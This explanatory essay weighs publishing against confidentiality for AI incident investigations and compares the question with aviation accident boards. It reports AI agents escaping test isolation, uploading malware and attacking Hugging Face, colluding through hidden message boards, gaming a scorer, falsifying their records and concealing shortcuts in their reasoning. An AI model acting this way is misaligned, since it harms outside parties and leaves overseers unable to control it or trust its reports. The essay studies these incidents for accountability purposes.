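# Should Investigations into AI Developer Failures Be Published or Kept Confidential?

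## What is an AI incident investigation, and what could be disclosed from it?

During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour, and the model used login credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

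Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test, had noticed. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Anthropic's own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which also covers two other break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic decided what to include in that account and had no settled practice to follow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that neither it nor the AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended).

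### The basic terms

An incident is a failure of an AI system or a developer's safeguards that caused harm or unauthorised effects. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The package upload was an incident. If Anthropic had spotted the open connection before any model used it, the misconfiguration would have been a near miss, with much the same lesson for engineers.

Legal duties often depend on whether an event caused harm or was a near miss, and definitions of an incident differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that have led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident"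 also requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts alleged near harms as well. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, requires injury or other harm for most of its categories, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. In aviation, Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, requires near misses to be investigated, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

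A notification is a short notice telling an authority or an affected party that an incident happened, and it usually goes out before anyone knows the causes. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The public learned of the incidents on 30 July. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The root-cause analysis, a structured inquiry into the underlying conditions that let the failure happen, can be left to the later reports.

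Investigating an AI incident means gathering and analysing evidence to establish what happened and why. The developer may do this alone. In a third-party investigation, outsiders do it, either at the developer's invitation or with powers given by law. EU air-accident law (EUR-Lex) defines a safety investigation as including drawing conclusions about causes and, where appropriate, making safety recommendations.

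Investigating an AI model involves unusual evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups it into activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools the model could use. The paper sorts possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a misleading instruction, and "cognitive errors", its term for observable failures to take in or act on information correctly. The package upload seems to have had all three kinds of cause, and the open connection was only the easiest to see.

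Findings are an investigation's conclusions about events, causes and remedies, as distinct from the raw evidence. They can change while the evidence stays the same. In July Anthropic called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment because, it said, the models had believed they were in a simulation. Its staff then re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, editing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5's behaviour did not change meaningfully when it was given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and concluded instead that the models had tended to reason towards whatever justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company said its early analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

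One answer to that problem is staged publication, which means releasing a first notice, then interim facts, then final findings. In aviation, IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) shows a preliminary report of facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months.

### Preventing a repeat and assigning blame

The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) gives two reasons to investigate a failure: to find its causes so that similar accidents don't recur, and to satisfy legal or administrative concerns, including claims and punishment. The Air Force keeps these purposes separate enough to run two inquiries into the same crash.

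Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes how the Air Force investigates serious crashes. A safety board convenes within days and has about thirty days to report. It can promise witnesses confidentiality and reach conclusions about causes without a substantial burden of proof. The purely factual part of its report is included in full in a separate legal board's public report. The other part, which contains the confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations, stays inside the Air Force and may be used only for prevention. Witnesses before a legal inquiry may have to testify under oath and may bring lawyers, and their statements can generally be used as evidence against them.

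One reason to write a separate safety report is to get full answers from witnesses. If a test goes wrong, the engineer who set up its network can best help prevent a repeat by explaining what they assumed, which check the team skipped, and why skipping it had become normal. If the same answer can reach a disciplinary panel or a plaintiff, the engineer has good reason to say less. Segura, in *How Privileged Safety Information Safeguards Mission Readiness*, argues on the Air Force's behalf that a safety inquiry open to such uses would become "just another legal investigation".

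The two purposes also call for different amounts of proof. A prevention report should still include a cause that is only fairly likely if it is easy to fix, but blaming someone on that evidence would be unfair. An inquiry into fault can end once it has established who breached a duty, while someone trying to prevent the next breach still needs to learn why this one happened.

Anthropic's July account focuses on preventing further failures. The company invoked the "blameless postmortem", a software-industry practice of reviewing failures without faulting individuals, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That approach is sensible for engineers, but the account would be little help to a court dividing responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular, because Anthropic deliberately did not address that question.

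Secrecy is only one way to keep prevention separate from blame. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil air accidents in the United States, publishes its reports and its determinations of cause, but they are not admissible as evidence in court. People also want more from an inquiry than prevention and blame. The Human Diver's *What is the purpose of an investigation* summarises the safety scholar Sidney Dekker's argument, which adds the question of what happened and the much harder question of why people had to suffer.

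### Who could read what

The company's lawyers are often among the first to read an investigation's findings, partly because legal privilege may then keep what they receive out of court. Staff need the causes in enough detail to change how they work. Affected parties need to hear early because they may not know anything happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected the intrusion. Regulators have their own channels, such as reports under the EU code, which go to the AI Office and national authorities and which the public does not see. Other developers run similar tests and may have the same fault without knowing it. The remaining audience is the general public.

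Independent evaluators can have access to more information than the public but less than the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report in May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR documented 44 incidents in that report in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted against their users' intentions. METR has also signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the Claude incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with its investigators.

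These readers need different information, and *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, proposes dividing it by function. The public may need to know whether the developer has paused access, who is investigating and when the next update will come, while officials and evaluators may need much more. This involves many separate decisions, as Anthropic's handling of the package upload shows.

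| What could be disclosed | What Anthropic told the public | Who could use more, or use it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| That the incident happened | Yes, on 30 July 2026 | Affected organisations, before the public |
| Whom it affected | 15 systems, one of them a security company's malware scanner | The owners of those systems |
| Sequence of events | A narrative summary | Investigators checking the account |
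| Causes | One explanation in July, a different one in September | Developers running similar tests |
| Remedies | Plans for monitoring and for securing test environments | A regulator checking that the changes were made |
| Raw transcripts | The transcript of this run | METR, which has access to others |
| Technical exploit details | The general method of attack | PyPI's operators, who received technical indicators |
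| Names | Irregular, but not the security company | The security company's customers |

So the result is partly published and partly confidential, and names are the clearest example. The public can understand how the attack worked without knowing whose scanner ran the package, and the AI Incident Database lists the victims only as unidentified companies. But withholding the name led the security firm StepSecurity to state within a day that it was not the company in question and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*).

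Raw evidence can also be disclosed selectively. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs, the training documentation and the record of changes to the system, and give them to investigators on request. In severe cases, investigators might also get access to the model itself so that they could reconstruct the event.

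Readers of a redacted report have to wonder what is missing. Investigators can partly address this by publishing a redaction statement, in which they say whether anything important was removed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, opens with one. According to the statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

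### The case for publishing

Anthropic went looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Within three days it had found three incidents of its own, the earliest from April, and in August it found a fourth from January. This is a direct example of one developer learning from another. But Anthropic needed to know only that models had escaped a test environment and roughly how, so a short public notice might have been enough.

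Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described what happened but left out the details that would show why the system complied, so outsiders cannot properly judge whether Microsoft's fix is adequate. Ezell and colleagues add that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Anthropic's change of mind fits this worry, because the July explanation was the more flattering one and readers who had only the July summary could do little to test it.

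People harmed by a failure are also owed an account of what happened to them, whether or not anyone else learns from it. The developer can give them much of this privately, but it cannot always reach everyone. On 30 July, for example, Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation. A public account can inform victims the developer hasn't reached, if it includes enough detail for them to recognise the event.

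### The case for confidentiality

Safety investigators themselves argue that confidentiality encourages candour. Segura credits it with helping to bring Air Force accident rates to historic lows, but the article comes from the Air Force's own safety centre and doesn't separate the effect of confidentiality from that of better aircraft or training. It is still plausible that confidentiality makes people more candid. Anthropic saw something similar in Mythos 5, which was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

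Liability gives the company a reason to disclose less. A good prevention report lists the precautions people failed to take, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same list. Anthropic wrote in July that it and Irregular could have validated every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs in real time and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. A developer that expects such admissions to be used against it in court may stop writing them down, or may choose not to investigate thoroughly.

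A detailed account of how an attack worked can also help someone repeat it, so OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* favours reporting vulnerabilities privately to the software's maker and avoids public trackers by default. Transcripts can also expose data the model took. In one of the other incidents, a Claude model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic said it withheld most transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and that it would work to release more once it could.

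## What have AI developers published about their own failures, and what have they withheld?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI each wrote a long technical account of the break-in, and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a third together. Readers can compare the three accounts to see what a developer leaves out when it investigates itself.

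OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a place on an internal service where they could leave each other messages, got access to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in large numbers. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

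### The warnings before the attack

Most of the timeline comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI says it had three chances to catch the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
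| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
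| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public learned whose models were responsible | Published a first statement |

Eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the first public statement, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post that accompanied the technical report, says the leaders who handled the 5 July alert had not known about the message board or understood why it mattered.

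OpenAI made one disclosure before the attack. On 6 July it privately told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about the flaw its agents had used. Companies normally handle software vulnerabilities this way, but the disclosure covered only the flaw. It didn't mention that agents in separate tests had started working together, which mattered more to other developers. That omission is hard to blame on secrecy, because the people in charge didn't know about it. A root-cause analysis of the 5 July outage might have revealed the cooperation if it had also examined why the agents were using the service. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed the tests within two days.

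### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement one day after making the connection. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a second, more capable model, and said both had been running with reduced refusals so the test would show their full ability. It called the findings preliminary and promised more. This first notice was fast and gave defenders at other companies the main point.

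The August report makes parts of OpenAI's July statement look worse. OpenAI wrote in July that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although in May one of its teams had seen agents get onto the internet. Whoever drafted the statement may not have known about this. OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity, but according to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The link between the two became clear when Hugging Face recognised two of the stolen credentials.

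OpenAI's description of the second model changed too. In July the company called it "pre-release", which suggested that it would eventually be released. On 28 July OpenAI added that it was a research prototype never meant for the public, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to the internal service. It stressed that this model was distinct from Astra and had different later-stage training. The July assurance was accurate as worded, since it covered only Hugging Face, but many readers will have taken it to cover the whole episode.

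Outsiders kept pressing OpenAI to disclose more. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, publicly called for "radical transparency" on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

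Hugging Face then published a 23-page report in late July, about four weeks before OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI contributed to that report, while OpenAI's own addition that week was a seven-bullet update to the July statement. The update disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services as part of the same incident. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

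The full report came 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. That is slow for a field where companies release new models every few weeks, but much faster than the twelve months allowed for a final report in aviation.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July. That evening, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices. They were due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

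The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in ordinary use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

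The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

All other questions were out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work. The researchers also could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

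METR received about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions along with its "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR's researchers saw no sign that it had. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. They also could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident.

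OpenAI supplied the transcripts in stages, which affected the findings. It first supplied about 80, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the researchers sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. On 3 August, METR had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and having METR publish sooner with a description of the gaps, and OpenAI chose the faster option. After METR's second draft stated that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simpler search and invited the researchers back. In a new sample of 100 messages, they could match all but one to an agent in the enlarged set.

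METR learned during this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. If it had published after the second visit, the public report would have had the same authors and much the same redaction statement, but would have lacked one of its most important findings. Who selects the evidence matters a great deal, and METR caught the problem only because it could check the transcripts against a second source, the message board.

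The volume of material caused another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and took no other payment. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported their warning that relying on Sol could weaken the investigation. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that the act was either. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out. METR also said that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

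### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR sent its first draft on 1 August and its last on 21 August. OpenAI returned comments four times, with redactions in at least the last three rounds. METR also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to some of OpenAI's other comments.

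The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, along with some figures and details of method. METR noted most of these omissions.

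The redaction statement at the top of the report covers any cuts that METR did not mark. But METR vouched only for its own conclusions, which covered seven questions. A reader who wants to know why OpenAI trained a model to be so persistent can learn from the statement only that METR did not need the answer to reach those conclusions.

METR also disclosed another pressure on its report. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they stood by their substantive claims, but did not say which decisions were affected. Few investigators disclose this sort of thing, so the admission makes the report more trustworthy in that respect. It also gives readers a reason for doubt, because they can't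 work out what a less worried author would have written. METR's wish to be invited again was enough to create this pressure without any threat from OpenAI.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI had read METR's drafts and used them in its own analysis, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
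|---|---|---|
| Missed warnings | Described, from May to July | Mostly out of scope |
| Scale of the collaboration | Described in general terms | About 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, with some 700 agents joining the attack |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find or steal solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Falsified records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | False outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts examined |
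| Origins in training | Cheating and unauthorised communication became more serious during training | Out of scope |
| Remedies | A plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | Out of scope |

The difference over motive matters because, if the agents wanted answers to a test, moving the answers somewhere safer would remove the temptation. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the required answers for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most of their later effort went into making the cheating look legitimate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the attack an elaborate cover-up. OpenAI's summary post comes close to METR's version, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking Hugging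 Face days after they had the right answer, but the technical report published alongside it still treats the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

METR's and OpenAI's statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. METR said the false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI had handed over. If OpenAI's monitors read those same transcripts, this contradicts OpenAI's assurance, though OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. METR described the cases it found as small and obvious tests, so the practical harm was probably slight. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and an outsider can't tell from the two documents which account is right. If METR and OpenAI had exchanged drafts, they would probably have found the conflict before publication.

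METR also provided most of what the public knows about the agents' attitudes. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, often because they wanted to help the other agents. METR searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. It also found few signs that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. OpenAI reached the same conclusion, which is reassuring about these models, but METR's search relied on Sol.

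OpenAI's report is broader because only OpenAI could write about its own alerts, training runs and repairs. It includes several claims that favour the company. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also wrote that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI tested them itself after the event, knowing what to look for, and METR's terms kept it from examining either.

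Hugging Face's report gave engineers more technical detail than OpenAI's did. Forlini observed that it contained lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's 37 pages were almost all text and omitted the exact prompt given to the agents. METR summarised the instructions but did not provide the exact prompt either. There may be good security reasons to leave out code, but they don't obviously apply to the prompt. OpenAI allowed METR thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning and printed about a dozen in its own summary post, so at least some of this material was safe to publish when OpenAI selected it.

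### Was the investigation independent?

The sharpest criticism came the next day from the news site Transformer. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jasper Jackson and Celia Ford (2026) gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and praised the three researchers, but objected that a company with strong personal, institutional and financial incentives had chosen both the investigators and the evidence. They added that OpenAI would also decide what to do about the findings, and that nothing would prevent the same arrangement next time. They quoted Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra has similarly argued that the public should not have to depend on companies to share data voluntarily.

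Other critics focused on what the reports left out. On 1 September Fortune (2026) collected the questions that commentators thought both reports had left open: why OpenAI had not had better security and monitoring, why it had not stopped the test and paused training once it discovered the message board, and why it had given METR so little time and so narrow a scope. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's report startling and OpenAI's disappointing, and complained that OpenAI had reflected very little on its decision-making and safety culture.

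OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and wrote that it was still reviewing how staff handled them. But neither report states who decided on 27 June that the test could go on, or what they understood at the time. Outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them took part in OpenAI's response, so the company may have further answers that it can keep confidential.

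METR considered the exercise an "excellent precedent". The investigators noted that OpenAI had let them in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions openly, and twice invited them back when they said the evidence was incomplete. No law required any of this. The results largely support their view. OpenAI let through a report that contradicted its account of the motive and fit poorly with its assurance about the logs, and a company determined to control the story would have fought harder over both. METR's agreement with Anthropic is an encouraging sign that the precedent may be taking hold.

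The critics are nonetheless right about the scope, which seems to have kept more from the public than the redactions did. METR could mark where a paragraph was missing and assure readers that it didn't matter. It couldn't give that assurance about subjects it never examined, which were the ones most likely to embarrass OpenAI's management. A voluntary arrangement may always have this weakness, because a developer can leave questions it dislikes out of the agreement. That doesn't settle whether a body with legal powers would do better.

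### Anthropic, Google and a government tester

Anthropic published a full account of its own break-ins within a week of finding them, without waiting for outsiders. Readers got it sooner than they got OpenAI's, but later had to discard part of it.

Anthropic has also searched about 481 million transcripts, and in October 2026 it disclosed unintended actions by its models. A search on that scale can find failures that a review of a few test runs would miss, but it is close to impossible for anyone else to repeat. METR needed AI help to get through 1,300 transcripts, and its evidence came with a message board that allowed an independent check on what was missing. An outsider reading the results of a much larger search has to trust the company's choice of search terms, the model that read the transcripts, and the staff who decided which results counted.

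Google's disclosure in the same month concerned a training error with no outside victim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model mentioned its shortcuts much less often, but partly because it had learned to take them without disclosing them. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google investigated the error and published the findings itself, and presented the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising written reasoning.

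This was a good failure to publish because other developers could easily make the same mistake, and the account identifies no victim and gives attackers little to use. Researchers elsewhere can test the general lesson on their own models, though only Google can confirm the numbers. Disclosing the error was also easy for Google because it supported the company's existing policy.

Organisations that test AI models can have failures of their own to report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. Like Anthropic in July, the institute investigated its own test and published the result. It has less reason to protect the model's reputation because it does not sell the model, but it still has an interest in defending its test environment. METR cited the report when noting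 that agents from companies other than OpenAI had also been found using improvised message boards. This suggested that the message boards were a problem for the whole industry, a question METR's agreement with OpenAI had put out of scope.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

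The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good reasons for sharing something with an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Deciding between the accounts would require seeing the messages and the policy in force when they were sent. METR's agreement with Anthropic avoids the problem by giving employees permission in advance. Without similar written permission, an OpenAI employee contacted by METR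 now has to guess how much it is safe to say.

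## How do aviation accident boards publish findings while protecting witnesses?

Congress has set rules for who may question witnesses after a plane crash in the United States, what investigators may publish, and what a court may do with it. An air traffic controller can consult these rules to learn what is safe to say to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), while an OpenAI employee who gets a call from METR has no such law to consult. The NTSB strictly protects some evidence, but it publishes far more about a single crash than any AI developer has published about a single failure.

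The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international standard for accident investigations. Its *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and leaves blame and liability to others.

### From the crash to the final report

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

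After an accident like this, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires the operator to keep all its records, internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the Board allows otherwise. The Board sends a "go-team" of specialists, who typically spend four to ten days at the scene, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*. They work in groups on subjects such as weather, air traffic control and human performance, and the head of each group writes a factual report.

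The NTSB recommended changes before it had fully explained the Washington collision. By March 2025 it had found that the design of the airspace posed "an intolerable risk to aviation safety", and that month it published a preliminary report with urgent recommendations. The Transportation Secretary acted on the recommendations at once. In July the NTSB held a three-day hearing and put the testimony in the public docket, an online file of the evidence. The docket eventually ran to more than 19,000 pages, as the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, noted in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (2026).

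On 27 January 2026 the Board's members met in public to debate the draft report. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), they approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The final report came out three weeks later. It was nearly 400 pages long, according to Skores's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*.

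The NTSB's final report on the DCA midair collision describes in uncomfortable detail what individuals did. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the full analysis a few days before publication. The controller handling both helicopters and airplanes that night told investigators about feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash. The controller later told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but they missed most of the instruction because someone on board had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds.

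The analysis identifies these people by job rather than name, which gives them little protection because their colleagues know who was on duty. The Board probably protects the controller more by reporting the controller's admission alongside failings by others. It found that the supervisor had enough staff to split the two jobs but had kept them combined, and that the tower's procedures gave no guidance on when an overloaded controller should ask for relief. It also found that the FAA had let helicopters fly directly beneath a busy approach path. Readers learn what the controller missed and why another controller might well have missed it too.

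### How companies take part

The NTSB has only about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, and can't keep an expert on every engine and cockpit display. It therefore invites organisations involved in an accident, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to help establish the facts as "parties". Only the FAA has a right to take part in an aviation investigation. The Board's staff do the analysis themselves, and its members decide on the probable cause, though any party may submit its own proposed findings.

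Parties must accept strict conditions to join an investigation. They may not withhold relevant information or send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents claimants. A company that reviews its own conduct after the accident must give the Board its findings, including any legally privileged material. The company marks the privileged parts, and the Board decides whether the investigation requires making them public.

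The Board has similar authority over trade secrets. It can publish confidential commercial information when it needs that information to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. METR had much less control over its report on the Hugging Face attack. Under the NTSB's rules, OpenAI could have objected to publishing more than 30 excerpts from its models' reasoning, but the Board would have decided.

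Parties also give up the right to explain the accident publicly before the Board does. After a crash, an airline may say when it bought the aircraft and when the last major inspection took place, but not that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems, because that is for the investigation to determine. Parties may share facts internally to fix a hazard, and a manufacturer may warn its customers once the investigator in charge has approved the text. Limits on discussing the probable cause last until the Board adopts its final report.

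A witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, and an investigator can remove a representative who does either. This helps an employee who wants to say something the company would rather keep quiet, although it doesn't stop the company from punishing the employee later.

The NTSB can issue subpoenas and enforce them in federal court, but its maximum fine in 2022 was only $1,850 per violation, although each day can count as a separate violation. Exclusion from an investigation is a more serious threat to a large manufacturer. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists non-public details about the NTSB's investigation into a door plug that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing.

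### What a court can use

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars both sides in a damages suit over an accident from using any part of the Board's report about it, as evidence or otherwise. Without this rule, a finding that the FAA ignored a known danger would greatly help plaintiffs, and the parties would have a strong reason to fight over each sentence of the report.

The rule covers only a "Board accident report," which the implementing regulation in the eCFR defines as the document containing the Board's determinations, including probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are a separate category, and litigants may use them. A family suing over the Washington collision could therefore rely on the investigators' facts about the blocked radio call, but would need its own expert to argue that the call caused the crash.

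Experts can't get around the rule by repeating the Board's conclusions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Companies also can't hide a damaging fact by giving it to investigators. In the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, parties promise not to claim privilege in later lawsuits over information they received by taking part in the investigation.

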